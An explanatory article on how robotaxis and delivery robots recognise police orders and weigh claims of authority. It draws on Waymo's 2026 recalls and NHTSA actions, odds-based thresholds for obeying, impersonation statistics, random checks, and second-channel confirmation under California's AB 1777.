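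The acted videos include double gestures of this kind, but the labelling test scored only the part aimed at the camera. A single actor also stood directly in front of the lens, so it was much easier to tell whom he was addressing than it would be on a road with several lanes. On such a road, the software has to use the direction of the officer's face, chest and arms, and it can check its answer against what other drivers do. If the officer waves and the car in the next lane sets off, the wave was probably for that car.

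Traffic lights make the problem harder for software that learns to drive by copying people. Bossen and colleagues point out that when an officer waves drivers forward under a green light, a model may be unable to learn whether the officer or the light made them go. Examples in which the officer contradicts the light are the most useful for teaching the difference, but they are less common. A developer may have to stage them on a closed road, with an officer waving cars through a red light and holding them at a green one.

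### Keeping the command in force

A stop signal usually takes a second or two to give, but the order may stay in force for several minutes. The officer lowers their arm, turns to the other traffic and perhaps walks behind a van, but human drivers know they still have to wait.

Software that judges each moment separately will not wait reliably. Suppose it checks ten times a second whether an officer is keeping the car stopped, and each check is 99% accurate. During a one-minute stop, about six of its 600 checks would be wrong on average. If errors were independent, the chance of a minute without one would be only 0.2% (0.99^600). Real errors tend to cluster, so this figure is too pessimistic, but a car that moved off at the first "no officer" result would still often move too soon.

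A driverless car stopped by a police officer needs to remember the order and stay put until it is released. The clearest release is a wave forward from that officer or a colleague. Another is good evidence that the police have left and the traffic lights are working normally again. Remote assistance staff can also release the car, provided they are not overloaded with calls from other cars. Losing sight of the officer should not count as a release, and neither should the passing of time.

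The drawback is that a prankster dressed as a police officer can signal "stop", walk away and hold up a car for longer. But when the person signalling looks like an officer, waiting longer usually does less harm than entering a junction against a real order.

### The recall over manual traffic control

Waymo's recall over police hand signals concerned failures at this last step. The company filed it on 19 November 2026 with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the recall stemmed from an incident in which a Waymo car followed an officer's directions, something then briefly hid the officer from view, and a collision occurred.

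The Chinese news outlet 界面 (2026) reports in *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车，因车辆可能无法遵守交警手势停车* that, according to NHTSA's notice, a car might stop for a law-enforcement officer's hand signal but not stay stopped, and could then enter the junction without permission and crash. The recall covers 4,488 vehicles with Waymo's fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems, running software from before an update of 17 September 2026.

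Press accounts differ on the number of vehicles and the date of the update. One report cited by The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* put the number at 3,871. Claims Journal says that Waymo completed the update on 6 November, not in September. Both dates could be right if the corrected software first appeared on 17 September and reached the last car seven weeks later. Either way, Waymo had fixed the fleet before it filed the recall, and no car had to go to a garage.

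The first four steps evidently worked in the case that led to the recall, because the car followed the officer's directions. One plausible explanation for what happened next is that the software stored the order as a fact about the officer it was tracking. If a lorry drives between the car and the officer, the sensors lose the officer, and after a short time the software may drop both the officer and the order from its picture of the scene. That picture then shows only a junction with no officer and perhaps a clear path. A designer can prevent this by storing the order as a fact about the car, such as "held at this junction by police", which stays in place when something blocks the view of the officer.

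A crash in Austin in May 2026 shows what such a mistake might lead to. According to Waymo's report, published by NHTSA (2026), police officers were directing traffic at a junction when a Waymo robotaxi arrived and stopped. After the cross traffic cleared, it drove into the junction. One of the officers had directed another car to enter from the side, and the two vehicles collided. The robotaxi was travelling at 8 miles per hour when it was hit. Nobody reported an injury, and both vehicles were towed.

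The Austin report does not mention a hidden officer, and neither Claims Journal nor 界面 says where the collision behind the recall happened, so these may be two different crashes. The Austin report also does not make clear whether an officer had told the robotaxi to wait or it had stopped only for the cross traffic. If it had stopped only for the traffic, the failure came earlier, because the robotaxi would have treated a gap in the traffic as permission to go when only the officers could give that permission.

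In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo said that its cars, when stopped or stopping for a school bus, sometimes drove on before the bus had turned off its red lights or folded away its stop arm. According to the report, Waymo had designed its system to avoid getting in the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. If that aim conflicted with the duty to stay stopped, a car could detect the signal correctly and still move.

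In November 2026 NHTSA began to examine whether Waymo's first software fix for the school-bus problem had failed, because most of the violations had happened after Waymo said it had deployed the fix, according to Claims Journal. It is therefore too early to assume that the hand-signal update has worked, particularly as people's hand signals are much less predictable than a school bus's flashing lights.

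### The traffic break and the freeway ban

In November 2026, a Waymo robotaxi tried to pass the California Highway Patrol on a freeway during a traffic break, in which one or more police cars switch on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes to hold back the traffic behind them. Rivers reports that the robotaxi drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked its way.

In a traffic break, police give the order only through how they move their cars, without hand signals. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, recalls that his first one after moving to California confused him. He stayed behind the patrol cars anyway, reasoning that an officer swerving with lights on probably did not want to be passed. The robotaxi's attempt to go round suggests that its software treated the patrol cars as slow traffic, although only Waymo's logs could confirm that. If so, the software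 failed to recognise the command, and better recognition of arms and hands would not have helped.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles soon barred Waymo from the state's freeways. The department listed the traffic break among its reasons, but its spokesman, Jonathan Groveman, emphasised that cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones. He called Waymo's driverless freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then suspended freeway trips across the country on 18 November.

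The second November recall deals with those closed lanes. According to Rivers, Waymo counted eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. It said none had caused a collision or an injury. When it filed the recall, Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy and was keeping its cars off freeways in the meantime.

Waymo had also recalled its cars over freeway construction zones earlier in the year. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), from July, gives two possible causes. The car might fail to recognise the construction zone, or it might drive into the zone because it puts too much weight on avoiding another hazard. Better perception would fix only the first problem. To fix the second, the designer has to change how the car ranks a closed lane against other dangers.

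Waymo described the recalls as standard steps in its approach to safety, and says its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. That figure could be accurate despite all these failures, because police direct traffic by hand on a tiny fraction of trips and a car that ignores them usually doesn't crash. A robotaxi that delays an ambulance may do serious harm without appearing in any crash statistics. Crash rates are the right measure of whether the cars are safer overall, but they are weak evidence of whether the cars obey the police.

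### Emergency scenes

In November 2025 a Waymo robotaxi carrying passengers drove through the scene of a felony stop in Los Angeles and passed close to a suspect lying on the ground. Police who are arresting someone have little attention to spare for traffic, so a driver has to infer from the patrol cars and the officers' behaviour that the order is to stay away. The robotaxi's route suggests that it failed to infer what the people and vehicles around it were doing. Waymo replied that it learns from unusual events like this.

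On 8 July 2026 Jonathan Morrison, administrator of the federal regulator NHTSA, wrote to the developers of driverless vehicles about what he called a clear pattern of interference with first responders. According to Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026), he cited vehicles that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. He addressed the whole industry, but Axios described Waymo, which was then running driverless cars in 11 American cities, as the clear target.

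In the letter, published by NHTSA, Morrison called this inability a "functional insufficiency" and said that emergency scenes were not rare "edge cases". In safety engineering, a functional insufficiency means that a system falls short even though no part of it has broken. For example, a driverless car may have working cameras and brakes, but its developers may not have trained it to interpret a flare on the road. Morrison told developers to focus their resources on the problem immediately and said that the agency would schedule meetings with them. He added that human drivers who obstruct emergency crews can be fined or even jailed.

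Most of Morrison's examples involve objects and scenes, with no person giving a signal, so a developer who works only on hand gestures would not address them. Flares and cones stay in place after the crew turns away, which in one respect makes them easier to obey than an officer, provided the software recognises them.

### Missed orders and doubted orders

None of these incidents appears to have been caused by a car treating an officer as an impostor. The evidence is strongest for the manual-traffic recall, since a car that did so would presumably not have followed the officer's directions at all. In the traffic break, the robotaxi fell back only when officers physically closed the gap, which fits a failure to interpret the manoeuvre. The evidence is weaker in that case and in Los Angeles, because a car that misses an order and a car that rejects it can behave in the same way. But Waymo's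 own explanations concern recognising a situation, setting priorities and staying stopped, not doubt about anyone's identity.

Programming the cars to give more weight to uniforms would therefore have done little to prevent these failures, because the cars had lost sight of the uniform or mistaken a traffic break for slow traffic. The incidents are also no evidence of how well the cars would resist a false officer. A car that misses real orders may also miss false ones, but an impostor can keep trying until the software recognises the signal.

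A company adding checks against impostors has to account for existing failures. If a car completes all five steps correctly 90% of the time, and a new check wrongly rejects one genuine officer in twenty, the car will obey real orders only about 86% of the time (0.90 × 0.95). Police officers already annoyed by robotaxis would notice the drop. The permissions table reduces this effect by requiring such checks for opening a door but not for an ordinary stop signal.

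## Judging a claim: a worked calculation

When a robotaxi has recognised what looks like a police officer and read the command, it still has to judge whether the officer is real. It can rarely be certain, so the designer has to choose how sure it must be before it obeys. The right threshold depends on how much harm it would do by obeying an impostor or ignoring a real officer, and it varies greatly from one order to another.

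### The rule

Let p be the probability that the claimant is genuine, C the cost of obeying an impostor, and R the cost of refusing a genuine claimant. Correct decisions count as costing nothing. A machine that obeys makes a mistake only if the claimant is false, so its expected cost, meaning the average over many such encounters, is (1 − p)C. A machine that refuses makes a mistake only if the claimant is genuine, so its expected cost is pR. It should obey when obeying has the lower expected cost:

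(1 − p)C < pR

which rearranges to

p > C ÷ (C + R)

The same rule is often easier to use when written in odds. The odds that a claimant is genuine are p ÷ (1 − p), and the machine should obey when they exceed C ÷ R.

Odds are convenient because each new piece of evidence multiplies them. The machine starts from the base rate, which is how often people who make this claim in this setting are genuine, before it weighs any cue. Expressed as odds, this gives the prior odds. The machine then multiplies them by the likelihood ratio of what it observes, which is how much more often a cue appears with genuine claimants than with impostors. This is Bayes' theorem in its odds form, and it turns the rule into:

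prior odds × likelihood ratio > C ÷ R

### Three orders, three thresholds

The costs in this table are illustrative. One unit is roughly the nuisance of a short, needless stop.

| Order | C: cost of obeying an impostor | R: cost of refusing a genuine claimant | Obey if the odds exceed | Obey if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raised hand meaning "stop" | 1 | 100 | 0.01 | about 1% |
| Wave through a red light | 200 | 2 | 100 | about 99% |
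| Demand to hand over a parcel | 5,000 | 10 | 500 | about 99.8% |

A robotaxi should therefore stop for a raised hand even if it calculates that the person is very probably an impostor, as the permissions table already requires.

When someone waves the car through a red light, the harms are nearly reversed. Obeying a prankster could put the car in front of cross traffic, while ignoring a real officer usually means a short delay and an annoyed officer. Under the permissions table, a robotaxi may obey a police officer here without a check. Given these harms, that is right only if at least 99 in 100 people who appear to be police directing traffic at a junction really are police.

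Handing over a parcel requires the most evidence. Suppose that half of the people who claim to be police officers and demand a parcel from a delivery robot are genuine, so the prior odds are 1. Suppose also that 90% of the genuine officers and 60% of the impostors wear a uniform. The odds that a uniformed claimant is genuine are then 90 to 60, or 1.5. This is far below 500, so the robot should keep its lid shut. The uniform's likelihood ratio does not depend on how readily people obey it. Bickman's experiment showed only that pedestrians readily obey a guard's uniform.

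Suppose the robot can confirm the claim by a method that succeeds for 99% of genuine officers and 0.1% of impostors. The likelihood ratio is 0.99 ÷ 0.001, or 990, which raises the odds from 1.5 to 1,485, so the robot should hand over the parcel. The confirmation matters far more than the uniform, because it alone would have raised the odds to 990.

The same figures can be used to calculate the value of asking for confirmation. With a uniform and no confirmation, p is 60%, so the expected cost is 0.4 × 5,000 = 2,000 units for obeying and 0.6 × 10 = 6 units for refusing. If the robot asks for confirmation and acts on the result, it wrongly refuses a few real officers (0.6 × 0.01 × 10 = 0.06) and gives the parcel to even fewer impostors (0.4 × 0.001 × 5,000 = 2), for a total of about 2. Confirming therefore saves about 4 units compared with refusing outright. If the delay and staff time cost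 more than that, the robot should refuse and tell the officer how to reach the company.

### Changing the inputs

All these numbers are guesses, so a designer should find out which of them could reverse the decision. In each row below, only one input to the parcel calculation changes.

| Change | Odds needed | Odds after uniform and confirmation | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 1,485 | Hand over |
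| Only one claimant in ten is genuine | 500 | 165 | Keep |
| Impostors wear uniforms as often as officers | 500 | 990 | Hand over |
| 1% of impostors pass the confirmation | 500 | 148.5 | Keep |
| The loss is 20,000 units | 2,000 | 1,485 | Keep |
| Refusing a real officer costs 100 units | 50 | 1,485 | Hand over |

The result depends heavily on the impostors' chance of passing the confirmation and hardly at all on the uniform. A company that wants to improve its parcel robot should therefore spend its money on the confirmation rather than on better badge recognition. The base rate also matters, because with the original costs and evidence, the robot should hand over the parcel only if at least about one claimant in four is genuine.

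For the red light, the designer can change the harm a mistake would do as well as the evidence. If the car's sensors can see that the junction is clear before it enters, C might fall from 200 to 20, which lowers the threshold from 99% to about 91%. If an ambulance is stuck behind the car, R might rise from 2 to 50, and with C still at 200 the threshold falls to 80%. A car that uses one fixed threshold for all red lights would refuse too often when an ambulance is waiting or obey too often when there isn't one.

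The decision to stop for a raised hand is the least sensitive of the three to changes in C. If C were ten times as high, the car should still stop for anyone with at least a 10% chance of being genuine. The exception is a place where stopping is dangerous, such as an empty street at night with a passenger inside. If C rises to 100 there, the threshold is 50%, and the car has to consider who is asking.

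### How often claimants are genuine

A designer needs a base rate for how often fake police officers pull people over, but nobody publishes one. Jalopnik's *I Want To Know How Self-Driving Cars Will Respond* asked how a car without a steering wheel or pedals could deal with a fake officer, and its writer knew of no definitive data on how often such stops happen.

Official figures allow a crude comparison of recorded impersonation with police contact. *Contacts Between Police and the Public, 2022* (Tapp and Davis, 2024) estimates from a US government survey that police initiated contact with 20.3 million residents aged 16 or older in 2022, including 12.4 million drivers in traffic stops. ShowCrime's *Nashville, TN Impersonation Map*, which draws on police data, gives a national rate of 7.6 recorded impersonation offences per 100,000 people in 2024. In a country of about 340 million, that is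 roughly 26,000 offences, or one for every 780 people the police contacted.

Odds of 780 would clear the threshold for the red light, and even the one for the parcel, before the machine had looked at a uniform, but both counts behind those odds are poor. The survey counts people, so a driver whom police stopped five times appears only once among the traffic stops. It covers stops and approaches but leaves out the thousands of drivers an officer waves through a junction. Anyone who never found out that they had met an impostor would presumably have reported the meeting as a contact with the police.

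The impersonation count is less reliable. The FBI's *Reported Crimes in Cyberspace NIBRS 2024* lists impersonation as a kind of fraud, and the category includes people who pose as someone other than police, so the figure of 26,000 is too high on that account. It is also too low, because many cases are never recorded. Al Ghareeb and Dodge (2023), in *An exploratory study of police impersonation crimes*, explain that victims fail to report, agencies fail to track incidents, and some jurisdictions have no specific offence to record. Many victims in the news reports they studied thought they had met a real but corrupt officer, so they would have had no reason to report an impostor.

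British data has similar gaps. When somebody asked Leicestershire Police (2021) how many reports of police impostors it had received, the force said it could not answer because the offence is "non-recordable". It could give only the number of arrests, which was two a year from 2018 to 2020.

A rise in arrests doesn't show how common impersonation is. RealClearInvestigations' *Playing Cops* (2026) reports that New York police arrested 1,474 people in 2025 for impersonating police or other public servants, 50% more than in 2024. Yet Al Ghareeb and Dodge cite a 1999 source that put the city's cases at over 1,000 a year, so the problem is not new. One arrest may also follow many encounters. In 73% of the 271 news reports Al Ghareeb and Dodge coded, the impersonator had done it more than once. A group of 26 in Delhi had cheated more than 100 people. Repeat offenders are easier to catch, so the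 73% figure is probably too high for impersonators in general.

Some people reported as impostors, however, are real officers. *Are You for Real?* describes local police responding to complaints about a suspected impostor who turned out to be an officer from another force in an unmarked car.

If the true number of impersonations were ten times the recorded one, the odds would fall from 780 to 78, and the car should no longer obey the person waving it through the red light. The data cannot rule out an error of that size in either direction.

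### The right base rate for each order

A better count of police contacts would still not settle the parcel case, because people who stop cars differ from people who demand parcels. Police stop millions of drivers but have little reason to take a parcel from a delivery robot at the roadside, while a thief has an obvious reason. The share of impostors must therefore be far higher among people who demand a parcel. Assuming even odds is a guess, but it is more sensible than assuming 780 to 1.

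The opposite is probably true of hand signals at a junction. In most of the police impersonations that Al Ghareeb and Dodge studied, the offender put emergency lights on a car and pulled people over. Jack Cole, a retired New Jersey detective, told RealClearInvestigations that every police impersonator he had come across used a car. An impostor has little to gain from standing in traffic and waving cars through a red light. A robotaxi can therefore reasonably assume that a person on foot directing a queue of vehicles is more likely to be a real officer than the driver of an unmarked car flashing its lights behind the robotaxi at night.

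How a claim arrives also matters. The FBI's *Scammers Impersonating Law Enforcement and Government Officials in Fraud Schemes* (2026) reports nearly 61,000 complaints between January 2025 and July 2026, with losses of more than $1.6 billion. The scammers mainly used the telephone and often faked a real agency's number. They called members of the public, not robotaxi companies, and a complaint is not a proven crime. Still, a caller can try hundreds of targets a day without leaving home, so remote assistance should start with lower odds that a claim is genuine when it comes by telephone than when it comes from an officer whom the car can see in the road.

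These gaps in the data don't change how the car should respond to a raised hand. It should normally stop unless fewer than one in a hundred of the people who signal to it are genuine, and the crime figures give no reason to think genuine signallers are that rare. Companies need better data mainly for orders where a plausible change in the base rate would change the decision, such as a wave through a red light.

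### When real officers look like impostors

A cue's likelihood ratio depends on how genuine officers behave, which can change quickly. Agents of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US agency that carries out deportations, have often worked in masks and unmarked cars. *ICE Fraud and Abuse* (Attariwala, McTernan and Ghura, 2026) argues that impersonators have exploited these practices and the agents' frequent refusals to identify themselves.

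Suppose that 2% of real officers and 40% of impostors cover their faces. A mask then has a likelihood ratio of 0.05, so it cuts the odds that the wearer is a real officer to a twentieth. If the share of real officers who wear masks rises to 40% and impostors mask as often as before, the ratio becomes 1 and a mask no longer helps to tell them apart. A robotaxi that still used the old ratio would refuse many real officers, and one that used the new ratio would lose a useful warning.

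Counts of fake ICE agents also show how much a base rate depends on who is counting. An FBI bulletin described in IBTimes UK's *Fake ICE Agents Exploit Trump Mass Deportation Fears* flagged at least five incidents between January and August 2025. CNN searched court filings, social media and local news and found two dozen in 2025, more than in the previous four presidential terms combined, according to Reason's *Even the FBI Thinks Masked ICE Agents Are a Bad Idea* (2025). Better reporting may explain part of the rise, because journalists were looking for such cases by then.

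The range of people whose claims might be genuine has also widened. Axios' *Trump's deportation push is rewiring U.S. policing, ACLU report says* (2026) reports an American Civil Liberties Union finding that more than 25,000 federal officers from outside ICE worked on immigration enforcement at various points in 2025. Software built on the assumption that each agency does only its usual work would have been out of date within months.

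Governments can also make cues more useful. California now requires police who are not in uniform to display their agency and a name or badge number while enforcing the law. If real officers comply, missing identification becomes strong evidence against a claim to be an officer. Displayed identification is weaker evidence for the claim unless somebody checks it with the agency, since an impostor can make up a name or number.

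### Cues that come as a set

When a machine sees several cues at once, it should multiply their likelihood ratios together only if the cues are independent among genuine claimants and also among impostors. An impostor who has bought a police vest is much more likely than other impostors to have a badge, because he has set out to buy a costume. RealClearInvestigations found that websites sell retired police vehicles, holsters and in some places bulletproof vests without checking that the buyer is an officer.

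The combined likelihood ratio of two cues is:

ratio for the vest × ratio for the badge among people who already wear the vest

Suppose 90% of genuine officers and 30% of impostors have a vest, and the same percentages have a badge. Each item then gives a ratio of 3. Treating the two as independent gives a combined ratio of 3 × 3 = 9. But if everyone with a vest also has a badge, the combined ratio is still 3.

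The error grows with every item. In April 2025, four armed men in police uniforms robbed a Brooklyn delicatessen. They showed badges, shouted "NYPD", tied a worker's hands with zip ties and used a black van like those the police drive. A machine might have counted the uniforms, badges, guns, zip ties, van and shout as six separate cues. At a ratio of 3 each, they would multiply to 729, enough to move even odds past the parcel threshold of 500. If the robbers had assembled the whole outfit for the robbery, the true ratio for all six together might have been about 3.

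An impostor can have many props even if they are crude. An officer writing for Police1 described arresting a man who had fitted his car with flashing headlights and a child gate made to look like a prisoner cage. The glove box held plastic handcuffs and a fake badge from the federal drug agency. The props did not fool the officers, but software that awarded points for each one might have given him a high score.

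A designer can avoid the problem by estimating one ratio for the whole outfit, the share of genuine officers who have all of it divided by the share of impostors who do. Extra gear should then add little. Evidence from a different source is more valuable, such as a crash the car's sensors detect or a long line of other drivers following the same person's directions. Those drivers are not fully independent evidence, since they may all be responding to the same uniform.

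A second officer is weaker evidence that a stop is genuine than it seems, because impostors can work in groups. In March 2026, a man in Florida with blue lights and a siren on his SUV retreated when the driver he had stopped asked for a second officer. But of the 197 news reports in Al Ghareeb and Dodge's study that gave the number of offenders, 158 (80%) involved two or more. Newspapers are probably more likely to report gangs than lone impostors, so the real share is likely to be lower, but asking for a second officer would not stop a well-organised group.

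### When impostors learn what machines obey

The base rate depends partly on the machine's own policy, because impostors go where they succeed. The calculation so far treats it as independent of that policy.

Suppose a city's delivery robots open their lids for anyone in a police uniform. In the first month, 100 real officers and 10 impostors ask a robot to open, so the prior odds that a claimant is an officer are 10. Of these claimants, 90% of the officers and 60% of the impostors wear the uniform, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and raises the odds for a uniformed claimant to 15. By the sixth month, more people have heard that the uniform works, and 200 impostors ask along with 100 officers, so the prior odds are 0.5. The share of impostors in uniform has also risen to 90%, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds for a uniformed claimant stay at 0.5. They have fallen from 15 to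 0.5 although neither the robots' software nor the police have changed.

Impostors adapt to whatever people currently accept. Al Ghareeb and Dodge found that during the COVID-19 pandemic some made traffic stops for supposed breaches of stay-at-home orders, a pretext that had not existed a few months before. A former police officer in Florida recognised a fake patrol car by its non-standard lights, but an impostor who hears about this can buy a retired police car.

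The company should therefore keep estimating the base rate after launch, using confirmed and rejected claims for each kind of order, rather than measure it once and build it into the software. It should also be wary of a cue that has been accurate for months, since that accuracy may attract impostors.

### Checking at random

A company can also make impersonation less attractive by checking some claims at random, including claims that look convincing. Let G be what an impostor gains if nobody checks, P the penalty he expects if somebody does, and q the share of claims the company checks. If every check exposes him, his expected gain is:

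(1 − q)G − qP

This is zero when

q = G ÷ (G + P)

If the company checks claims often enough, a thief expects to lose by making a false one. Suppose a parcel is worth $200 to him and a failed check brings a penalty equivalent to $1,800. The company then needs to check just over 10% of claims (200 ÷ 2,000). If the only penalty is wasted time, worth $20, it needs to check about 91%. A low rate of random checks therefore works only if the robot also records the impostor and the company reports him.

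P includes both the sentence and the chance that the police catch the impostor. RealClearInvestigations reports that impersonating an officer is a felony in all but five US states, and that most of those states set sentences of about five years. But Leicestershire Police arrested six people between 2018 and 2020, which led to only two charges. A long sentence may add little to P if impostors hardly ever receive it.

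Checks are also imperfect. If a check exposes an impostor with probability d, the rate becomes:

q = G ÷ (d × (G + P))

With the $20 penalty, a check that works 80% of the time could not deter the thief even if the company used it on every claim, because the required rate would be 114%. If the company checks only after the robot has obeyed, the thief keeps his $200 even if he is caught, so the rate must exceed G ÷ P, or 11% in the $1,800 example.

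The checks must be unpredictable and must not depend on how confident the claimant seems. Random checking assumes that impostors weigh gains against losses, which may be true of thieves but less so of a teenager who wants to see a robotaxi stop. It reduces the number of attempts but does little for the person harmed by one that succeeds. With the figures used above, the delivery robot should still confirm every demand for a parcel. Random checks suit orders that the machine normally obeys at once, such as a request to move away, because checking everyone would delay too many real officers.

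### Costs that fall on different people

The rule adds up losses as if one person bore them all, but the company that chooses the numbers often bears only a small part. If a robot gives away a customer's parcel, the customer may lose 5,000 units while the company refunds 100. A company that counts only its refund would require odds of 10 instead of 500. At a red light, the company could demand too much evidence instead of too little. A crash would be expensive for the company, but most of the harm from ignoring a real officer falls on people waiting for an ambulance. If the company counts only a tenth of that harm, R falls from 2 to 0.2 and the odds it requires rise from 100 to 1,000.

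This is a fairly strong objection to letting the company choose C and R. A designer still can't avoid them, because any policy on when to obey implies some ratio of C to R. Writing the numbers down at least lets a regulator or assessor see whose losses the company left out. A regulator could also set minimum values for harm to passengers and bystanders.

### Harms that are rare and hard to price

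In rare cases, obeying an impostor can be fatal. In June 2025, a gunman arrived at the home of Melissa Hortman, a former speaker of the Minnesota House of Representatives, in an SUV with police lights, and killed her and her husband when they opened the door. Any number assigned to such harm would be disputed, and nobody knows how often an impostor who wants a robotaxi's door open intends violence.

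Al Ghareeb and Dodge classed the motive as violent in 23 of their 271 news reports, or 8.5%. Newspapers favour violent crimes, so the true share could easily be a tenth of that. Suppose a designer rates the harm from a violent attack at 100,000 units and the harm from any other false order to open the door at 50. The average harm C is then about 8,500 if 8.5% of false orders are violent, and about 900 if 0.85% are. If refusing a real officer does 10 units of harm, the odds that the officer is real must be at least about 850 to 1 in the first case, and 90 to 1 in the second, to justify opening the door.

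The large uncertainty makes no difference to the decision here. A uniform with a ratio of 1.5 falls far short of both thresholds unless nearly all claimants are genuine, and the confirmed odds of 1,485 from the parcel example would clear both. The designer needs a precise value for a life only when the plausible range of thresholds includes the machine's odds. Even then, it is safer to get more evidence or choose an action that does less harm if the claim is false than to try to refine that value.

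Rejecting a true claim of authority can also be catastrophic. In Midland, Texas, Officer Nathan Heidelberg answered a panic alarm at a house at 1:30 a.m. and announced that he was a police officer. The homeowner took him for an intruder and shot him dead. In Atlanta in February 2026, a homeowner shot and wounded a man who falsely claimed to be police and tried to kick down the front door. In both cases, a shouted claim at night was poor evidence, and neither homeowner could have undone a mistaken shooting.

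The harm from refusing, R, depends on how the machine refuses. Jalopnik suggested an emergency ignition button that would let a passenger escape from a fake officer. A robotaxi that speeds away from a real officer might hit him or start a chase, so R is much greater for driving off than for staying put with the doors locked. If a designer used the same R for both, the car would drive off too readily.

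### People who do not look the part

A machine that relies on cues will make more mistakes about people who have real authority but look unusual, such as a volunteer firefighter who has driven straight from home, a road worker in a borrowed coat, or an officer whose religious headwear doesn't appear in the software's training pictures.

Suppose that 10% of genuine firefighters and 40% of impostors lack standard gear. Missing gear then has a likelihood ratio of 0.25. But among volunteers who arrive from home, perhaps 70% lack it, so their ratio is 0.7 ÷ 0.4, or 1.75. Say the prior odds are 200 to 1 that a person directing traffic at a fire is genuine, and a volunteer in jeans waves a robotaxi through a red light. The general ratio lowers the odds to 50 and the car refuses, whereas the volunteer ratio raises them to 350 and it obeys. A car using the general ratio would repeatedly refuse genuine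 volunteers, and a good average score could hide this if volunteers were a small part of the test.

A person's sex barely helps distinguish real police officers from impostors. Al Ghareeb and Dodge could identify the offenders' sex in 197 news reports, and 180 of those involved only men. But most American police officers are men too, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Using race or accent could be worse, because a model may learn from old pictures that officers usually look a certain way and then doubt those who do not.

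It is better to rely on cues connected with the work, such as where the person is standing, what equipment is in use and whether there is a fire, because they don't penalise a genuine worker for an unusual appearance. The choice of cues matters most for orders with high thresholds. At a threshold of 1%, a volunteer in jeans can stop a robotaxi as easily as a fire chief in full uniform, but at 99% the volunteer may need a quick way to prove the claim.

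## Confirming a claim through a second channel

A volunteer firefighter in jeans can quickly prove their role if the fire service's dispatcher tells the robotaxi company that the volunteer is working at a fire. The dispatcher is a second channel, a source outside the claimant's control that can confirm a claim.

The person making a claim must not control the channel used to confirm it, because an impostor can prepare anything he supplies. Suppose a man in police uniform tells a delivery robot to open its lid and gives a telephone number for "the station". If an accomplice answers, he will vouch for the man regardless, so the call adds no evidence. The robot's operating company has to take the number from its own list, not from the number shown on an incoming call, which a scammer can fake.

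The choice of question matters as well as the choice of channel. An impostor can use a real officer's name, and if asked "Do you have an Officer Lopez?", a dispatcher may truthfully say yes while Lopez is across the city. It is better to ask "Who is at Fifth and Mission, and what have they closed?", because the impostor can't supply the answer. The reply also shows whether the order fits the job the officer is doing.

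### The available methods

The times in this table for dispatch calls, signed messages and electronic credentials are estimates.

| Method | Time needed | What it proves | How it fails | Who has deployed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call to a known dispatch number | A minute or more | The agency has someone at that place doing that job | Dispatchers are busy, and may not know about federal agents or plain-clothes officers | Open to any company with a list of numbers, but California's law does not require it |
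| Remote assistance | Seconds, if staff are free | What the car's cameras show | A good costume fools people too, and staff can run out | Waymo and other robotaxi companies |
| The company's emergency line, or a voice link on the car | Up to 30 seconds to reach a person in California | Somebody has the number or is standing by the car | The claimant makes the call | Compulsory for driverless cars in California since July 2026 |
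| Signed message from an emergency vehicle | Under a second | Equipment holding an agency's key sent the message | Thieves can steal the equipment, and officers on foot may not have it | Not required by California's law |
| Officer's electronic credential | A few seconds | The person holds a card or phone that an agency issued | Theft, lending, or misuse by the real holder | Not required by California's law |

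When someone who claims to be an officer calls the company's emergency line, the call only repeats the claim, because the caller chose the channel. The company can confirm the claim by checking with the agency the caller names, using a number the company already had. Remote assistance also doesn't confirm who the person is until someone contacts the agency.

An agency can also send the car a signed message. The agency's equipment uses a secret key to compute a signature from the message, and the car checks the signature with a matching public key, which cannot produce signatures. A trusted authority issues a certificate confirming that the public key belongs to the agency. The message should include the time and place, or an impostor could record a genuine one and play it back later or elsewhere. The certificate can also list the orders its holder may give, so that a tow truck could warn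 cars to slow down but not order them off the road.

A message authenticated with an agency-issued key can serve as a second channel even though the officer carries the equipment, because the agency decides who gets a key and the claimant can't make one. This protection depends on the agency keeping control of its keys. If a police force sells a retired patrol car without removing or cancelling its key, the buyer can send valid messages. Cancelling a key helps only once driverless cars receive the cancellation, which may take time if they are out of contact.

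A card or phone credential would suit an officer on foot or the volunteer in jeans. It proves that an agency issued the credential, but not that the holder is on duty or that their role covers the order. The thieves at Easynet, the London internet company, had a valid card. A PIN would make a stolen card less useful, though an officer at a shooting may not have a hand free to type one.

These methods suit different orders. The parcel calculation showed that letting few impostors through matters most, so a slow call to dispatch is worth making before a robot hands over goods. When an ambulance is stuck behind a robotaxi, a call takes too long, and a signed message would be much more useful.

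### What California requires

California's Assembly Bill 1777, passed in 2024, added section 38751 to the state's Vehicle Code, which took effect on 1 July 2026. Under the text published by FindLaw, companies that run cars without a human operator on board must keep an emergency telephone line open whenever a car is on a public road. Someone who knows the cars' situation must answer within 30 seconds. Each car must also have a two-way voice device that lets a nearby official reach such a person within the same time.

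The person who answers must be able to immobilise the car, let the official move it, or make it move as the official directs. An impostor who passes as a police dispatcher on this line could therefore stop a car with a passenger inside. The section requires a fast answer but doesn't specify how the company should find out who is calling. Its voice-device requirement also doesn't cover driverless lorries of 10,001 pounds or more.

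California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) turned the law into permit conditions. Under its *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, companies certify that they meet the 30-second standard. San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA (2025), also asked for monthly figures on how many calls staff answered within 30 seconds, one minute and two minutes, in a December letter prepared with the city's police and fire departments. A city needs such figures to tell whether the line works when demand is high.

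The rules are also stricter about the link between a car and its remote staff than about the link that first responders use. SFMTA (2025) noted in a June letter that the draft required backup networks and monitoring for the staff link but not for the responder link, and the adopted rules keep that difference.

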